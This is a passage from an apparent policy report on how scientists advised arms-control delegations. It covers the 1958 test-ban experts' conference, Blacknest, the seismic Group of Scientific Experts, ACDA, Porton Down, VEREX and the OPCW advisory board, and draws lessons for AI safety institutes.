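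The evidence so far shows that institute staff have reached BWC members at least once, through a UN briefing, but does not show their test results reaching a formal meeting. The results may have been used there without attribution, and the records for the OPCW and the NPT are too thin to rule out a direct citation. Unattributed evidence is of limited use in a dispute, because a delegate who says that AI can now guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure needs to be able to name the test if another delegate asks how anyone knows.

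## How technical advice reached earlier arms-control delegations

Governments sent scientists to arms-control talks decades before AI safety institutes existed. Most of these scientists came from weapons laboratories, defense ministries and universities, and few worked for a foreign ministry. From 1961 to 1999 the United States also had a separate arms-control agency with its own scientific advisers. These cases suggest that a delegation can get good advice from another ministry, as long as giving it is part of someone's regular job. They also show that things can go wrong when leaders don't tell the scientists how much certainty a treaty needs.

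| Case | Who employed the scientists | How their findings reached negotiators | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Weapons laboratories, defense bodies, universities, White House | The scientists did the negotiating | Test-ban talks, tied to one monitoring plan |
| Technical Working Group 2, 1959 | Much the same | The scientists did the negotiating | No agreement on small underground tests |
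| Blacknest, from 1961 | Britain's nuclear weapons establishment | Advice to government and to negotiators | Better ways to tell explosions from earthquakes |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | National research institutes | Standing group under a disarmament conference | A network that the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961–99 | The agency itself, with outside help | A seat at interagency meetings; some delegations | Several treaties, mostly under presidents who wanted them |
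| Porton Down | Defense ministry | Advisers to delegations | Hard to separate from other influences |
| VEREX, 1992–93 | Mostly governments | Official report | Negotiations that failed in 2001 |
| OPCW advisory board, from 1998 | Universities and laboratories | Advice to the director-general | Advice that members may use or ignore |

### Geneva, 1958: scientists as negotiators

By 1958 both the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, but President Eisenhower first wanted scientists to work out whether anyone could detect secret tests. Premier Nikita Khrushchev agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) lists the American advisers' employers, which included the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, the Defense Department, the Air Force, two universities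 and the White House science office. The State Department sent only junior diplomats. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly helped decide what his side would accept.

American officials chose delegates partly for their views on a test ban. One official advised against picking any of the "extremists" on the issue as chairman, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three members chosen as an opponent of a ban (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). The Livermore scientists stayed in touch by cable and telephone with the physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue.

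The delegates had very little guidance. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that they had a "purely scientific technical job" and that he didn't expect them to need political instructions. The State Department wrote a position paper, which other departments cleared, but it left the scientists free to decide almost everything. They reported home every day but never received fixed instructions.

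The hardest question was about underground tests, and it was partly political. A deep underground test may produce only a tremor that looks like a small earthquake, without the radioactive debris that a test in the air spreads. A seismologist can tell the two tremors apart if enough stations clearly record the first movement, because an explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually pulls it inward in some places. Small explosions need stations closer together, so someone had to decide how small a secret test the United States could tolerate before anyone could say how many stations a treaty needed.

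Scientists had urged the administration to choose a figure, but it didn't. In April the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led a government study of a test ban, presented his conclusions to the National Security Council. The council spent about 40 minutes on how a ban would affect American and Soviet military strength and about five on detection. Bethe's panel had no seismologist, although seismology turned out to be the hardest part of the problem.

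In Geneva, the Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 stations. The Western side calculated that identifying 90% of underground explosions of one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650. The British physicist William Penney then presented a compromise designed for five-kiloton explosions, with about 170 stations on land and several on ships. The system would identify about 90% of earthquakes of that strength as natural, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to check. Fisk asked Washington whether this was an acceptable risk but couldn't get an answer. The delegation agreed anyway. The seismic calculations were based on a single American underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957.

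The scientists did better on questions that evidence could settle. Herbert Scoville, an American adviser at the talks, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet side had used theory to argue that listening posts could hear explosions from very far away. Overnight, three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical range was much shorter. Scoville says the Soviet scientists accepted these conclusions with only minor changes. He also recalls an American who cited a success in hiding the radio signal from an explosion, then had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet underground, which greatly amused the Soviet side.

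The conference led Eisenhower to propose test-ban negotiations on August 22, the day after it ended, and to offer to stop American tests for a year once negotiations began. But the experts' report tied the negotiators to one plan. Fisk had suggested describing several possible systems, but his Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only one. For the next three years the talks started from 170 to 180 stations. Jacobson and Stein point out that without this constraint, negotiators could have traded extra stations for fewer inspections. A group of scientists had in effect decided how much cheating the United States would risk, because nobody more senior had done so.

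### The dispute over small underground tests

Five underground American explosions in October 1958 supplied some of the missing seismic data, and American seismologists concluded that small tests were considerably harder to identify than the conference had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When American, Soviet and British scientists finally met to discuss it in November 1959, as Technical Working Group 2, they couldn't agree on how strong a tremor an explosion of a given size would cause.

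Barth gives the formulas that the two sides fitted to the data. M is the seismic magnitude, Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give similar magnitudes for a 20-kiloton test, 4.95 and 5.07, but for a one-kiloton test they give 3.65 and 4.2. The two sides therefore disagreed most about small tests, which a country trying to cheat would be most likely to conduct. The gap mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. By the American figures, about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton test. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000, and the final Soviet report in 1959 estimated 3,000.

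Much of the argument was about which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from an explosion because he considered them unreliable. The Americans replied that he was throwing away valid data. Each side also criticized the other's instruments.

According to the theory of *decoupling*, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. American scientists calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might escape detection. Bethe had argued in 1958 that decoupling wouldn't work. By 1959 he had changed his mind and defended the theory in Geneva, though he strongly favored a test ban and the theory made one harder to get. The Soviet scientists rejected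 the theory.

Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about the merits of a ban. The official records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for each side to interpret them in its government's favor. Moving the American scientists to the State Department would hardly have changed how they interpreted the data.

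A third group came closer to working together. In May 1960 scientists from the three countries met in Geneva to plan research on detecting underground tests. Mikhail Sadovsky, a Soviet seismologist, admitted that identifying explosions much smaller than five kilotons would be very difficult. But a summit in Paris collapsed the same month, and on May 27 Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would not conduct experiments on its own territory. Three days later Sadovsky had to tell his colleagues that test explosions were unnecessary without a definite prospect of a control system. According to Jacobson and Stein, the reversal embarrassed the Soviet scientists considerably, though the two sides had already disagreed about decoupling experiments and how long the research should last.

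The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The 2025 conference paper *Science, Diplomacy and Nuclear Dealmaking* uses that treaty to argue that nuclear agreements often serve to resolve political conflicts beyond the technical question at hand. The seismic dispute only partly fits this view. Politics ended the joint research, but there was also a real technical obstacle, because in 1963 nobody could reliably identify small underground tests from a distance.

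### Weapons laboratories and Blacknest

Throughout the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1962, the American negotiating team in Geneva included at least one scientist. Most of the scientists involved in the policy worked for the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories. Both bodies opposed a test ban as a separate measure. The State Department therefore got much of its advice from people whose employers wanted the talks to fail.

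The laboratories were right that small tests were hard to identify, but a diplomat had no easy way to tell a sound technical warning from an institutional preference. Jacobson and Stein recommended that leaders hear from several scientists who disagreed, ideally in the same room. They thought a scientist would have to concede certain facts when a well-informed opponent raised them, as Bethe did over decoupling.

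Delegations continued to borrow experts. One was Ted Bowyer. According to his biography in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), he spent several years as a scientific adviser in the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and served as a technical adviser to US delegations in Geneva and Vienna. Someone with a career like this gets to know the negotiators and their arguments without joining the State Department.

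Britain kept its expertise in a small group at Blacknest, a site near the nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston. Peacock and Bartholomew (2024), in *Seismic Data Archive in the United Kingdom to support Nuclear Test Monitoring*, date its work on "forensic seismology" to 1961. The purpose was to advise the government on how to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. The group had much less money than its American counterparts, but senior managers let the scientists drop whatever wasn't working. The scientists made important advances in combining signals from groups of seismometers, which helps pick out a faint explosion from background noise.

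Blacknest's job stayed much the same while its employer changed. The group belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority in its early years and later to the defense ministry, and then a contractor ran it for the ministry, according to AWE Blacknest. None of these employers was the Foreign Office. This is some evidence that a clear, lasting task matters more than which body hosts the group. However, all the employers were responsible for nuclear weapons work, so these changes were less drastic than moving an institute from a science ministry to a foreign ministry.

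The British advice reached negotiators partly in writing. In April 1976 Britain submitted three papers on seismology to the disarmament conference in Geneva, including one on how to process recordings to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. A defense minister told Parliament in 1991 that Blacknest's work on verifying a test ban was of "international importance" (Hansard 1991). Young and Peacock (2016), in *UK National Data Centre archive of seismic recordings*, say that Blacknest gave significant technical advice during the negotiations that led to the 1996 treaty. Both work at Blacknest, so their account is not independent, but it agrees with the rest of the record.

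The weapons establishment has since prepared for talks that may never happen. Its aim, according to Plant's *Arms Control Verification Research at AWE* (2016), is to put the government in "a position of strength" if it takes part in negotiations. Between 2005 and 2010 a project with Norway was central to this research, according to *The disarmament laboratory* (2019), a history from the Finnish institute FIIA. Norway has no nuclear weapons and isn't allowed to learn how to make them, so the partners had to find ways to show that a state had dismantled a warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

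### A monitoring network before there was a treaty

The most successful case began with Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two scientists at Sweden's defense research institute who attended a meeting of seismic experts in Geneva in July 1973. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they concluded that such occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda.

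The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976, to design an international system for detecting seismic events. The group first met eleven days later. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and the conference also invited non-member countries, including Australia and Norway. The group was not allowed to negotiate a test ban, and for political reasons it had to confine itself to seismology.

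Under the basic design in place by 1978, more than 50 stations around the world would record tremors and send data to international centers, which would locate each event. Stations would routinely send short summaries, such as a signal's arrival time and strength. They would send the full recording, a much larger amount of data, only on request. In early trials, staff read the measurements off paper records and sent them by telex over lines that weather services used.

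The group then tested its design on real earthquakes. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* Weapons, describes three global trials:

| Started | Who took part | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analyzed the same events |
| 1991 | Similar participation | Digital data, direct computer links and a fourth center in Canberra |
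| 1995 | 60 countries, with 43 main and 90 supporting stations | One center, in Washington, and continuous data from the main stations |

The second trial led the group to replace its several data centers with one and divide the stations into a main network and a supporting one. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, concluded in 1996, they could adopt a seismic system that already worked. The third trial continued until 2000, while the treaty's new organization in Vienna took over the software and procedures.

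Dahlman chaired the group from 1983, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but his explanation for it is plausible. The group had only two chairmen in 20 years, although international bodies usually rotate the post. It met for four weeks a year, and hundreds of people in many countries worked on the stations and data centers between meetings. Governments also found it easier to pay for equipment because the group was formally linked to the disarmament conference, whereas the international network of AI safety institutes has no such link.

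Dahlman led a diplomatic conference's technical group for more than a decade without working for the foreign ministry. He spent his whole career at the Swedish defense research institute, according to the Asan Institute. His employer had to let him spend a large part of that career on the group's work.

The group couldn't make governments want a treaty, but *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) claims that it helped keep the idea of a test ban alive when there was little political appetite for one. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, though the monitoring stations are operating. Governments may try the same approach again. An issue published in July 2025, which included VERTIC's *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of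 biological weapons control* (2025), also covered a request for UN members' views on a new scientific and technical group for nuclear disarmament.

### A separate agency for arms control

In September 1961, President Kennedy's administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which grew out of a small office in the State Department. Spurgeon Keeny, who had advised the 1958 delegation, explained why the agency was made separate in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997). Kennedy's advisers thought that the State Department would care too much about relations with friendly countries, and that the Defense Department would seek security by building weapons. A separate agency could give the president options that neither department would offer.

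ACDA analyzed possible agreements, helped prepare American positions and supplied negotiators. Its director joined the secretaries of state and defense on the committee that settled policy on the test ban. Unlike the State Department before it, the agency had its own scientific advisers, but the Defense Department kept Project Vela, the large research program on detecting nuclear tests. ACDA had enough expertise to question other agencies' findings but relied on them for much of the laboratory work.

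ACDA's effect is hard to measure because it was created under Kennedy, who wanted a test ban. Under Eisenhower, the departments couldn't agree to present a complete American draft treaty, and he didn't force them to; Kennedy's administration presented it. Jacobson and Stein, writing five years after ACDA's creation, thought that Kennedy's determination had mattered more than the change in organization.

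Keeny credits the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) with much of the work on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it pursued despite the State Department's opposition, and with leading roles in agreements on nuclear missiles in the 1970s. He later served as ACDA's deputy director, so he had reason to think well of it. But he admits that its success always depended on the president. Under Ronald Reagan, its leaders opposed arms control about as often as they supported it. At the end of the Cold War, George H. W. Bush and a few State Department officials bypassed ACDA and made major progress.

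The agency's technical advantage also faded. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* found that other departments had built their own arms-control expertise and that ACDA was losing its place in the chain of command for negotiations. ACDA kept an advantage in a few areas, including chemical disarmament. Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, cited a State Department inspector who had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Tierney thought the main treaties were already in place and that other departments could carry them out.

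The timing of the agency's closure was political. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, considered ACDA a leftover from the Cold War, according to ADST's *ACDA USIA merger into State* (2016). In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the merger as one of its concessions to get the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate. State Department leaders had wanted ACDA for years, so the merger was an "easy sacrifice", according to the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999).

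John Holum, ACDA's last director, could do little to resist the agency's merger into the State Department. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, he recalls that all four of the agency's assistant director posts were vacant and that Helms could refuse to act on nominees. Holum negotiated terms with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright instead. The agency and its 250 employees joined the department on April 1, 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999).

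The terms were meant to keep the agency's advice independent inside a larger department. An under secretary of state could attend the National Security Council's meetings on arms control, disagree there with the secretary of state, and write to the president through the secretary. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that critics doubted this could last. An under secretary who openly contradicts the secretary may not stay long in the job. Keeny expected the department to neglect the specialists, because it controlled their budget and had its own diplomats' careers to consider.

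Holum came to agree with much of this. In a briefing published by the Acronym Institute in 1999, he said the merger would protect the independent advocacy that had justified a separate agency. He later complained that the government was ignoring the merger's terms. In the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, he asked why the United States was "degrading its capability" to design, negotiate and enforce treaties such as the chemical weapons ban.

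The history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives some support for keeping technical staff close to the negotiators, since the agency could develop an option that other departments disliked and take it to the president. It gives less support for putting those staff in the foreign ministry. Kennedy's advisers had rejected the State Department as a home for the agency, and complaints about lost expertise grew after the agency moved there. The department's 2025 reorganization moved many of the same duties again.

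### Porton Down and the experts on biological weapons

Porton Down, a defense research site in southern England, has worked on chemical weapons since 1916 and on biological ones since the Second World War. It now belongs to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which still sends specialists with British delegations. Porton Down's scientists could tell diplomats from experience what a weapons program involves, because Britain once had programs of its own.

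The microbiologist David Kelly had one of the best-known careers of this kind. He led microbiology at Porton Down in the 1980s, joined visits to Soviet biological facilities in 1991, and inspected sites in Iraq for the UN. He later advised the defense ministry's arms-control staff while on secondment. When diplomats asked him whether inspectors could recognize a disguised weapons plant, he could answer from experience. It is harder to identify particular British positions that changed because of Porton Down's advice. The laboratory also has an interest in the outcome, because any strict inspection system would cover its own research on dangerous pathogens.

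In September 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether anyone could verify compliance with the treaty. The official in charge of verification at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency led the American delegation. The group met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, according to the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993). The measures ranged from satellite surveillance to interviews and sampling at laboratories.

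VEREX had to examine these measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", so it didn't have to decide whether governments should adopt them. That made agreement easier but left the hardest question to a special conference in September 1994. Its agenda included a "decision on any further action", according to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994). The members created a new group to draft proposals for strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to consider measures from the VEREX report "as appropriate" and to include its proposals, also "as appropriate", in a legally binding agreement.

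The VEREX experts' work went directly into the instructions for a negotiation, which is about as much as a technical group can hope for. The negotiation still failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put defense and commercial secrets at risk. VEREX had listed ways to check on laboratories, but it couldn't settle how much intrusion to accept for greater certainty. Eisenhower's administration had avoided a similar question in 1958.

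### The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board

From the start, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required the OPCW's director-general to have a permanent board of independent scientific experts, which began work in 1998. Its 25 members serve three-year terms and may serve two in a row. The director-general asks the board questions and passes its advice on to member states. The board can set up temporary groups with outside experts on specialized subjects, now including AI.

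Most board members have other jobs, at universities, companies or government laboratories. Christopher Timperley, a chemist at Porton Down, chaired the board for several years in the 2010s. While he was chair, the board examined 60 chemicals that police forces might use for riot control and found that only 17 met the treaty's definition. A government that disliked this finding could ask about the chemistry without accusing Britain of anything.

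The board's advice isn't binding. Its members had warned for years that drugs which act on the brain, such as powerful anesthetics, are not riot control agents. Member states voted only in 2021 to declare that spraying such drugs for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty, and Russia and China voted against. Several governments had campaigned for the decision, and OPCW members, unlike BWC members, can decide by vote when they fail to reach consensus.

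### Lending scientists to diplomats

Jacobson and Stein considered whether the State Department should employ its own scientists, and thought that access to another agency's scientists was not enough. Asking for help takes time and coordination, so a diplomat who needs a figure by the afternoon may do without it. The people who answer also naturally follow their own agency's priorities and share some of its opinions.

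But they also saw why putting scientists in foreign ministries might fail. Scientists who stay for many years lose touch with research, and those who come for a short time spend much of it learning how the ministry works. Good young scientists might not want the job at all. Losing touch with research may be an even bigger problem in AI, where methods go out of date in months.

They suggested a national scientific institute whose staff would do their own research, help the government with technical questions and occasionally spend time in departments such as State. They said the government could create one or expand an existing body such as the Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST, the home of the US center for testing AI. They wanted scientists to have a career to return to, so that a year or two among diplomats would not hurt their prospects. The bureau's work on measurement had little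 to do with their argument.

Diplomats would also have had to change, or a scientist on loan to them would have had little to do. Some scientists in the test-ban talks found professional diplomats less willing than senior politicians to learn the technical details. These diplomats thought that negotiating skill was what counted and that knowing too much about the subject might even hinder an agreement.

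Informal teaching sometimes worked better than official technical conferences. In March 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, came to Geneva with other American scientists to answer questions, mainly from delegates of eight countries that had recently joined the disarmament talks. Many of those delegates had not distinguished between detecting an underground tremor and proving that a bomb had caused it. By April 2 the Swedish delegate was telling the conference that he saw no real difference between American and Swedish scientists' views on detection.

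Two weeks later the eight countries jointly proposed a commission of scientists to examine suspicious events. An early draft had made it fairly clear that a country would have to accept inspections on its territory. The Indian ambassador, Arthur Lall, insisted on vaguer wording, which he thought would place the proposal midway between East and West. When the American and British delegations asked whether inspections would be compulsory, the eight declined to explain their text.
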